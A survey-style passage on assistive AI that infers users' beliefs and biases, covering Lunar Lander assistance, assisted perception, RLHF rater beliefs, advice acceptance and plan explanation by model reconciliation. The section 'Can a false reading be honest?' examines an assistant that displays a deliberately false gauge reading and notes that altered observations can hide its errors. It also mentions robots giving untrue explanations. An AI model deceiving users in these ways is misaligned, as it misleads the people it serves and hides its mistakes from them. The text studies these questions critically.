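
Transfer corrects how a user reaches the next state, but not which state they choose. A driver who overestimates the risk of the fast lane will steer toward the slow lane and expect to end up there, so the assistant will take them there. The method therefore works better for mistakes about controls than for mistakes about risks.

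### Simulated users with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues first simulated two users on a 7 by 7 grid, where any square could be the target. One user confused the keys in the same way everywhere, and the other confused them differently depending on position. The learned dynamics became more accurate with more tasks, and they were easier to learn when the confusion was the same everywhere. The action intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

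In another simulation, the keys accelerated a moving point, but the user thought the keys set its velocity and that inertia did not exist. As a result, the user steered the point back and forth around the target or out of bounds. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs exactly, and with its help the user tended to steer the point straight to the target.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether knowing the internal dynamics improves reward inference. A simulated user with uniformly scrambled keys gave demonstrations on the grid. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm found accurate rewards when given the learned internal dynamics. They judged accuracy by how much true reward a policy collected after being trained on the inferred rewards. Estimating the rewards and internal dynamics together did better than chance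 but much worse than learning the dynamics first. The users in these simulations were programs that followed the assumed choice rule.

### Twelve people try to land

In the Lunar Lander game, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Reddy and colleagues treated each of nine landing sites as a known task. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. Because the order varied, some people received assistance before they had played alone, so the assistant used a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each person's own play and confirmed that it was the same as the one the assistant had used.

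To represent users' beliefs about the game's physics, the researchers drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters and gave each setting a probability. Users' play best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one, as if they underestimated the forces on the craft.

With assistance, people landed successfully more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. They also rated their experience from 1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree:

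| Statement | Alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". People felt they understood the physics better with assistance, but the assistant had adapted the controls to their misunderstanding, so they may have been no better prepared to fly the craft alone.

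The study is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the algorithm found what people believed. The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and people went from 18 actions per minute to 84. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort. They compared assistance only with no assistance, so an assistant that only slowed the craft might have worked as well.

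### Temptation and ignorance together

Reddy and colleagues fix the rewards, learn the beliefs, and then infer other rewards. Evans and colleagues infer preferences and beliefs together, using Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to many hypothetical people. Those people can be impatient in the same way as the diner in Çelikok and colleagues' doughnut test, who plans to walk past the shop but gives in at the door.

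Evans and colleagues also distinguish two types of planner. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this change of mind and a *sophisticated* planner does. On the street grid, the naive walker takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and gives in. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the shop. We can infer from the naive walker's path that they must like the café more than donuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

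In another example, a walker goes to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. A model without planning types infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

The researchers compared such inferences with human judgements. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had earlier favoured the café, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. Of another 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, which allows for an even split, so this is weak evidence of a majority, but it does show that many people weren't simply counting visits.

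### If the model of the person is wrong

Any method of this kind can identify only the errors its model includes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann noise. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away, and an observer who expects only noise will conclude that the farther reward isn't much better.

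A wrong assumption about the person's options can be just as harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot interprets a person's feedback as evidence for the opposite of what they want.

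*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a nearly correct model of a person can still give arbitrarily wrong rewards when tiny biases in the person's behaviour are constructed to cause this error. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models help.

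People's mistakes also change as they learn, but the Lunar Lander method assumes that their internal dynamics stay fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. They consider learners whose average regret approaches zero and learners who approach an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

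A method can also identify beliefs more accurately without predicting behaviour better. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that infers people's beliefs without any examples labelled with the correct beliefs. In one test using the language model Qwen3-32B, the method identified beliefs with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for direct prompting, but it predicted actions with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 91% for direct prompting.

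Sometimes the machine's world model is the faulty one. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a learner's wrong beliefs about the state add a separate term to its error about rewards, beyond the error from limited data. *RENEW* (2026) has people correct the machine by comparing imagined sequences of events. A person asked which sequence they prefer might pick one in which a robot teleports through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner, but would reject it if asked which is more plausible. Judging plausibility relies on the same physical intuitions that the Lunar Lander study found unreliable, so this method should work better for errors about solid walls than for errors about inertia.

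### Changing what the user sees

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to what a person sees or hears. The assistant changes the user's observations rather than their actions. *Seminar* (Stojic, 2020), an announcement of a talk by Reddy, describes both methods as making the real world feel more like the user's internal model.

In *assistive state estimation*, the assistant first works out its own belief b about the present state. It then predicts the belief u that the user would form after each observation it could show them, and picks the observation with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

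KL(b ‖ u) = Σ b(s) log [ b(s) / u(s) ], with the sum over states s

The divergence is zero when the two beliefs are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a lander is either tilted or level, and the assistant is 90% sure that it is tilted. It can set the needle of a tilt gauge in three ways:

| Needle setting | User's belief that the lander is tilted | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| True angle | 60% | 0.226 |
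| Exaggerated | 85% | 0.011 |
| Strongly exaggerated | 99% | 0.144 |

The first figure is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), using natural logarithms. The assistant picks the middle setting. The strongest setting does badly because it almost rules out a possibility that the assistant still considers 10% likely. If the user became certain of the tilt, the divergence would be infinite.

To predict u, the assistant needs a model of how the user interprets observations. After each round, it asks what the user was trying to do and computes a good policy for that task. It then looks for the model that makes the user's actions most probable. As in the 2018 work, this inference relies on knowing the task, but the assistant doesn't need to know the task while it is helping.

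### Four tests of assisted perception

Twelve people, with an average age of 25, took part in all four tests:

| Task | What the assistant controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a handwritten digit | Which row of pixels appeared next | 74.2% accuracy, against 71.7% with random rows (p < 0.01) |
| Steer a racing car with delayed video | The image on the screen | Better driving scores (p < 0.001) |
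| Find the way around a simulated building | Which nearby object a message mentioned | Reached the goal sooner (p < 0.01) |
| Keep a lunar lander level | The angle of a tilt indicator | Less tilt (p < 0.05) |

Reddy and colleagues assumed they knew the user's limitation in the first two tasks, and the assistant had to learn it in the other two. In the navigation task, they left some objects off the participants' map. The assistant learned that people ignored messages about those objects, and instead mentioned distinctive objects that were on the map. An assistant that skipped this learning step did not significantly improve people's ratings.

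In the lander game, the researchers faded the craft into the background so that players relied on the tilt indicator. The assistant learned that players inferred a smaller tilt than the indicator showed, so it exaggerated the displayed tilt by an amount that varied from player to player. Players found the tilt easier to notice (6.33 out of 7, against 5.67 without the exaggeration), but felt hardly more able to correct it in time (4.58 against 4.42, not a significant difference).

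The assisted rounds always came last in these two tasks, so practice could explain some of the improvement. But performance stayed roughly level during the unassisted rounds and improved sharply when assistance began.

Reddy and colleagues could measure whether people performed better, but not whether their beliefs had become more accurate. They did measure beliefs in simulated users who had to find their way around a house. Assistance raised the share who reached the goal from 73% to 100%. The average log-probability that users gave to their true position rose from −1.70 to −0.72, equivalent to probabilities of about 18% and 49%.

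### Can a false reading be honest?

Reddy and colleagues write that their method can "trick" a person into a correct estimate. In the digit and navigation tasks, the assistant only selects which true information to show. The racing assistant shows its best guess of the current view, which is fair if the driver knows it is a guess. The tilt indicator is harder to defend because the assistant deliberately displays a wrong angle.

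One can argue that a gauge is meant to inform, so when the true tilt is 10 degrees, a reading of 15 that the pilot takes for 10 is better than a reading of 10 that they take for 5. The pilot still chooses what to do, and the assistant doesn't need to know what they want, so it has no reason to steer them towards a goal of its own.

But the false reading helps only while the pilot misreads the gauge in the expected way. If they learn to read it correctly, they will overestimate the tilt. If they pass the figure on to a colleague, they will misinform that colleague. Reddy and colleagues assume that people don't change how they interpret observations once assistance begins, but report that such changes tend to improve performance in practice.

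Altered observations can also hide the assistant's own mistakes. The video in the racing game froze for five steps out of every ten, and the assistant filled the gaps with predictions. With the gaps filled, drivers' average agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25. If the assistant had predicted a bend in the wrong place, drivers would have had little reason to doubt it.

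Telling people about the alteration would remove much of the objection. Some car mirrors carry a warning that objects may be closer than they appear, which corrects the driver's interpretation without changing the image. A pilot could knowingly agree to use a gauge that exaggerates, but might then allow for the exaggeration and lose the benefit. None of the four tests compared people who knew about the alteration with people who didn't.

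### What raters think the AI can do

A person can also be wrong about the AI itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, examine how such mistakes affect the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their example, a rater compares a short drive along a cliff edge with a longer, safer route. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff route. If the car then copies that route imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

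They propose that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

exp(α G₁) / [ exp(α G₁) + exp(α G₂) ], where G = Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)

A(s, a) is how much better action a is than what the rater expects the AI to achieve on average from state s, and α sets how consistent the rater is. Suppose a risky action leads to either a win or an equally large loss, and a safe action earns nothing. The risky action is better only if the AI will win more than half the time, so the rater's answer depends on how skilled they think the AI is.

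Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best trained policy. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy's return is at most δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, this is 20δ. If there are several errors, δ is the largest. The theorem assumes noiseless ratings of single steps, a separate table entry for every state, and a policy that follows every rating. The proof also treats the ideal beliefs as the true values of actions under the best trained policy, which doesn't follow from the definition.

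They tested the effect of such errors on a simulated 7 by 7 grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the simulated rater assumed a rate of random movement that could be wrong. The average rewards after training were:

| Rater assumes | Agent: 0% random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
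| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs about the agent gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who thought it made no errors produced a better policy than one who knew its error rate. Aiming for accurate beliefs about the AI is therefore a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always produce the best policy.

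To see whether real raters behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 138 people remained, 46 in each group.

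People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31), and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence and left out almost half of the recruits. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an AI can shift ratings, but Dandekar and colleagues did not train a system on these ratings to find out how much the shift matters.

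They recommend showing raters how the current system behaves before asking for their preferences. Since a video can also mislead, they count showing one as honest calibration if the examples are representative of the system's real behaviour, and as manipulation if they are not. Because this test applies to the evidence shown and not to the belief it produces, the exaggerated tilt indicator would count as manipulation even when it leaves the pilot with a true belief.

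## Trip-planning advice: when a person's goals and biases are both unknown

The Lunar Lander assistant could work out what people believed because it knew where they were trying to land. An assistant that helps a visitor plan a day in an unfamiliar city doesn't know what the visitor enjoys or what mistakes they tend to make. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant for this situation. "Zero-shot" means the person has never solved this problem before, so there are no earlier choices to learn from. The assistant can only suggest actions, and nothing happens unless the person acts, whereas the car in the shared-driving model acts unless the driver overrides it.

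In De Peuter and Kaski's model, the person first thinks of their own action, following the Boltzmann rule. They then use the same rule to choose between that action and the assistant's suggestion, with a different β because this choice is easier. They value both options using their own view of the problem, which may be wrong, so a good suggestion can look bad to them. The assistant keeps a probability for each combination of tastes and biases, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every response. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't separate tastes from biases. The assistant can make progress only because De Peuter and Kaski tell it which kind of bias to look for in each task.

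### Choosing what to suggest

The assistant uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, the kind of search through simulated continuations that AssistanceZero also uses. Each simulation begins with one hypothetical person drawn from the assistant's current beliefs. At each step, the assistant tries the suggestion with the highest value of

average result so far + c √(log N / n)

Here N is the number of simulations that have reached this situation, n is the number that tried this suggestion there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term makes the search more likely to try suggestions it has rarely tried.

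Simulated people who respond the same way share a branch of the tree, so the averages along that branch reflect what the response reveals about them. A suggestion can therefore score well partly because different kinds of people would respond to it differently. In the trip-planning task, the assistant ran 750,000 simulations for each suggestion but looked only two steps ahead.

### A day out and a shop

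De Peuter and Kaski's simulated visitors choose from 100 sights, each with a location, a visiting time, an admission fee and some of 20 topics. A trip's value is an enjoyment score multiplied by a cost score. The enjoyment score is the visiting time multiplied by the share of topics that interest the visitor, divided by a 12-hour day. For example, six hours at sights where half of the topics interest the visitor give a score of 0.25. The cost score falls from 1 for a free trip to about 0.5 when the fees reach the visitor's budget.

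About half of the visitors have an *anchoring bias*, which makes them refuse any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that knows a visitor has this bias could get them to a museum 900 metres away by first suggesting something halfway. According to an appendix in the 2022 preprint of *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant could tell with 95% accuracy whether a visitor had the bias after two interactions.

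De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with no help and with three kinds of automation. One watched the visitor plan and then took over, another first asked the visitor to compare pairs of trips, and the third planned by itself but sometimes handed a decision back to the visitor. Over 75 simulated trips, advice led to significantly better plans than any of these once the visitor had acted or answered 18 times. Advice started more slowly because every change had to go through the visitor. A version that could also edit the trip directly was ahead after 8 interactions, but the visitor couldn't stop it from making a bad edit.

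In another task, simulated shopkeepers decide how much of three products to make over 50 steps. Unsold stock costs money to store, and running out drives customers away. Each shopkeeper plans for a single demand figure, which is the true average plus θ standard deviations. If demand averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, an optimist with θ = 1 plans for 5 and a pessimist with θ = −1 plans for 3. The average rewards over 20 runs were:

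| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shopkeeper alone | 123.7 |
| Automation that sometimes hands back a decision | 163.1 |
| Automation after watching 10 decisions | 165.6 |
| Shopkeeper, with advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Shopkeeper, with advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true rewards | 187.6 |

Advice raised the reward by 61.8, or by 51.8 when the assistant wrongly treated every shopkeeper as unbiased. Inferring the bias gave a smaller but statistically significant improvement. In the trip-planning task, assistants that assumed every visitor had the anchoring bias, or that none did, fell significantly behind after 11 interactions. Until then the bias hardly mattered, because visitors prefer nearby sights anyway.

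De Peuter and Kaski think that advice did better mainly because people can reject it. A bad suggestion usually has no effect, unlike a bad automatic decision. The advising assistant estimated the visitors' tastes only slightly more accurately than the automated planners did.

However, the simulated people chose by the same rule that the assistant assumed, so the experiments don't show what happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong. De Peuter and Kaski also tuned how random these choices were, so that the simulated people needed help but were sensible enough to benefit from it. Real people can make mistakes both when they accept advice and when they reject it.

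### A good plan, half followed

Suppose a visitor can spend the afternoon in a park, worth 0.5, or take a boat to an island, where the path to the right leads to a castle worth 1 and the path to the left leads to a marsh worth −1. The best plan is to take the boat and turn right. Without advice, this visitor goes to the park, and they always turn left at a fork out of habit. If they accept the assistant's suggestion to take the boat but then turn left as usual, they end up in the marsh and are 1.5 worse off than with no help.

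Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example with the same payoffs, in which the person would choose at random at the fork. If the person accepts each suggestion with probability α, suggesting the best plan is worth

(1 − α)/2 + α²

The first term is for staying in the park. The second is the chance of taking the boat, α, times the average value of the island, which is also α. For the visitor who always turns left, the island is worth only 2α − 1. The table shows the value of suggesting the best plan to each visitor, compared with 0.5 for giving no advice:

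| α | Chooses at random at the fork | Always turns left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suggesting the boat helps the random visitor only if α is above 50%, and the left-turner only if it is above 75%.

Dieckow and Murena therefore plan for what the person will actually do. They replace the task's transition probabilities with

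P(s′ | s, suggest a) = α p(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) Σ π(b | s) p(s′ | s, b)

where π is the person's *fallback policy*, the one they follow when they ignore the suggestion. The best policy in this modified MDP is the best advice. It can't be worse than no advice, because the assistant could always suggest actions with the same probabilities as the fallback policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already shown how to compute recommendations that are guaranteed to improve on a baseline policy even if people follow them only some of the time. Dieckow and Murena's method also estimates α and the fallback policy as it goes.

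### Learning from acceptance and rejection

Dieckow and Murena's assistant updates its beliefs using the probability of the action it sees. That probability is (1 − α)π(b | s) for any action b, plus α if b is the suggested action. Suppose the assistant thinks α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and it suggests turning right to someone who would otherwise choose left or right at random. If they turn right, the probability that α is 0.8 rises from 50% to 60%. If they turn left, it falls to 20%. Turning left is stronger evidence because a person who ignored the suggestion might have turned right anyway.

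Before each suggestion, the assistant samples several possible combinations of the person's goals and biases from its beliefs, works out the best advice policy for each, and picks a suggestion at random from the average of those policies. Unlike De Peuter and Kaski's search, this method doesn't look for suggestions that would reveal more about the person.

Dieckow and Murena tested the assistant on a small grid where simulated users were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it significantly outperformed an assistant that suggested the best route for the task, and did as well as one that knew the user's behaviour from the start. When users became less willing to accept suggestions over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments, like the machine in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*.

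In a separate test with deliberately wrong parameters, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. The island example helps explain why. If the assistant thinks the left-turner accepts 90% of suggestions when the true figure is 25%, it suggests the boat and the visitor gets 0.25 on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, the visitor goes to the park and gets 0.5, when the boat would have been worth 0.77. The losses are similar, but only the overestimate leaves the visitor worse off than with no help.

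Treating α as constant is also a simplification. In the model in *More Than Irrational* (2025), people tend to accept direct guidance when they are uncertain and rely on their own judgement when they are confident. If that is right, suggestions have the least effect on mistakes people are confident about.

People may also reject a good suggestion because it is too much work to check. A programmer might accept a small correction but refuse a rewrite of the whole program. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this as

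P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ [gain − ρ g(d)]))

Here d is how far the proposal is from the current version, g(d) is the effort of checking it, ρ is how much that effort puts the person off, and κ is how decisive they are. In one of the paper's examples, the gain is d, the effort is d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but their response is most informative about ρ at a distance of about 3, where they accept only 18% of the time. A smaller change takes so little effort to check that ρ hardly affects the answer, and almost everyone rejects a much larger one.

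An assistant may therefore learn most from a proposal the person will probably reject. In simulations where effort was the main obstacle, a planner that took this into account did better than planners that ignored effort or looked only one step ahead. But the calculation at distance 3 treats the person's tastes as known. If the assistant is unsure of those too, a rejection may just mean the person didn't like the proposal.

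### When the person and the AI share their evidence

People can also rely on advice too much. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study a person who has private information and must combine it with a recommendation from an AI. They divide the effect of the advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

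The value is how much a perfect reasoner who already had the person's information would gain from the AI's information. The penalty is how much the person loses by using that information imperfectly. For squared error and related measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that the penalty equals the average gap between the person's decision and the best one, measured in the same way. If the penalty exceeds the value, the person would do better without the advice.

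One cause of misuse is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time when choosing between two equally likely diagnoses, and they agree on one. If their judgements were independent, both would be right with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The shared diagnosis would then be correct with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94%.

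But suppose the AI has read the same scan as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion. Its agreement adds no information, so the probability is still 80%. Suppose the doctor is then offered a bet that pays 1 if the diagnosis is right and loses 9 if it is wrong, which is worth taking only if the probability is above 90%. A doctor who thinks the probability is 94% expects to gain about 0.41 and accepts, but the true expected value is 0.8 − 1.8, or −1. Without the AI, the doctor would have declined and lost nothing, so misusing the AI's information, which is worth 0 here, lowers the expected value by 1.

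If the AI were independent, the same doctor would be right to accept whenever the two agreed, and would gain 0.28 on average across all cases. If the AI instead repeated the doctor's judgement in some cases and was independent in the rest, its advice would harm this doctor once it repeated their judgement in more than about 22% of cases.

Amin and colleagues work out a more general case in which a person estimates a number. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of a piece of evidence, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If λ is below one half, the AI helps even a person who neglects correlation. If λ is above one half, a weak AI does harm. The table uses their formulas with λ = 0.7 and a precision of 1 for both the person's evidence and their prior knowledge. It gives the average squared error:

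| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse, the middle one works well with the person, and the strongest does better alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, letting it work alone will eventually give the best results unless people learn to use its advice better. Their model assumes that the person and the AI share a goal and that the AI knows this goal. Even with a very good map, an assistant that doesn't know which sights a visitor likes can't take over so easily.

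### When the wording changes the decision

Even accurate information can lead to a worse decision if the AI words it badly. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) call this *rhetorical misalignment* in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They measure it as the expected payoff of a person who uses the AI's information perfectly, minus that of a person who responds to it as people actually do. This is similar to Amin and colleagues' penalty for misuse, but here the wording causes the loss.

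Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered about six multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. That figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4% for GPT-5.1, but 6.6% for a small model based on Llama 3.1. With all eight models, people changed more answers from wrong to correct than from correct to wrong.

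Participants also explained their changes, and the researchers looked for signs of known biases. In 58.9% of the explanations they classified, participants had deferred to the AI as an authority. One participant correctly answered a question about a patient who had earwax but reported hearing well, then was inclined to change the answer after the AI mentioned that the wax might be causing unnoticed hearing loss.

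This is good evidence that the analyses helped people overall but occasionally misled them, and weaker evidence that the wording was the cause. The models gave wrong answers in 35% of cases, and people with a correct first answer abandoned it more often when the model was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%). Some people might have changed their answers on a second look without any AI. Participants explained their changes only after seeing the correct answer, which may have influenced their explanations.

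To test the effect of wording alone, Cheng and colleagues gave all eight models the same set of medical facts to write up. A language model then simulated two readers, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show six common biases. With GPT-5.1's text, the Bayesian reader was right 92.3% of the time and the biased reader 91.9%. With text from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 80.1% and 74.0%.

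This suggests that some texts are more likely to mislead a biased reader. But the Bayesian reader's accuracy also ranged from 74.9% to 93.6% depending on which model wrote the text. If every text had conveyed the same facts, a reader unaffected by wording should have done about equally well with all of them. The weaker models may have left out or garbled some information, so the comparison doesn't fully separate wording from content.

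## A search-and-rescue robot: explaining a plan by correcting a person's model

The car in the shared-driving model could only work around its driver's overestimate of the accident risk, but a robot that can talk can try to correct a person's mistake. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose plan is the best one in its own model but looks wrong to a person with a different model. The paper treats an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that makes the plan the best one there too, and calls finding those changes *model reconciliation*. Earlier systems usually justified a plan in terms of their own model, which helps only someone who already knows that model well.

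Both models list the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Actions always have the expected effect, so a plan is a fixed list of actions, and its cost is the sum of their costs.

### One fact out of five

Suppose a robot has to reach a room in a damaged building, while a commander outside follows it on a map from before the disaster. There are three routes, and the robot knows five things that the commander doesn't:

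1. Rubble fills most of the main corridor, so getting through takes 12 minutes, not 4.
2. The door to the east wing, which used to be locked, has burst open.
3. The ceiling at the far end of the east wing has fallen in, and nothing can get past.
4. The west corridor takes 7 minutes, not 8.
5. A wall has collapsed in a storeroom that isn't on any of the routes.

The commander thinks the east wing would take 5 minutes if the door were open. The table gives the cost of each route in minutes:

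| Route | Robot's model | Commander's model | Commander after fact 1 | Commander after facts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| East wing | no way through | no way through | no way through | 5 |
| West corridor | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robot takes the west corridor, which is 5 minutes faster than the main corridor in its own model but 4 minutes slower in the commander's. Fact 1 is the only single fact that is enough to justify this choice to the commander. The robot can leave out the other facts, even though the commander will still be wrong about the length of the west corridor and about why the east wing is impassable.

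Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation is *complete* if it turns the person's model into a model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

After fact 1, both sides equal 8. Every change to the person's model must also agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a robot could give explanations it knows to be untrue. Here, the robot could justify its plan by claiming that the main corridor is on fire.

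### How much to tell

They compare four kinds of explanation:

- A *model patch* gives every difference between the two models.
- A *plan patch* gives only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan.
- A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the person's model.
- A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later.

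| Explanation | Facts told | West corridor looks best? | Still looks best after any later fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Plan patch | 4 | No | – |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes |

The plan patch fails because the main corridor still looks like a 4-minute route. The minimally complete explanation works at first, but if the commander later learns fact 2, that the east door is open, they will expect the robot to go that way because they don't know about the ceiling. Telling them fact 3 as well prevents this.

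The original example involves Fetch, a real robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and crouching. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan needs no separate crouch. A person who knows none of this will think the tuck is unnecessary. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person then learns that moving also requires crouching, they will expect a separate crouch, and the plan will seem to lack a step. The minimally monotonic explanation, which later corrections won't undo, is that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires crouching. It doesn't mention that moving requires a tucked arm, so a minimally monotonic explanation doesn't always include the minimally complete one.

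### Searching between two models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot starts from the person's model and tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on until its plan is optimal in the corrected model. In the corridor example, this takes at most five trials.

To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the robot starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. A set is safe only if the plan stays optimal when the robot leaves out any part of it. Facts 2, 4 and 5 pass this test. Leaving out fact 3 alone makes the east wing look passable, so the robot can ignore every larger set that contains fact 3. With 10 differences there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible models. In four test problems, skipping such sets reduced the number the robot had to examine to between 32 and 128.

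For each trial, the robot has to find the optimal plan in a new model, so the search soon becomes slow. In one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with 3 differences and nearly two hours with 10.

The explanations were sometimes much shorter than the full list of differences. In problems with 10 differences, the minimally complete explanations contained one to three facts and the minimally monotonic ones one to five. In a set of delivery problems with only five differences, both kinds contained four or five facts. Chakraborti and colleagues created these differences by deleting parts of the robot's model at random, so they may not resemble the mistakes people make.

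### Students as robots and commanders

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) then tested the idea on people in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first part, 22 students took the role of the robot. Each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map.

Twelve of the students only had to convince the teammate that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such explanations, but these students did so because they were told to be brief. The first group had little reason to be brief, since the maps were small and there was no time limit.

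Students were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan with a particular alternative or worked out the costs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, suggest letting people name the alternatives they have in mind, so the robot only has to show why its plan is better than those.

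In the second part, 27 people played the commander. The robot showed them a route on each of 12 maps, and they had to decide whether it was the best route or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also skip a map.

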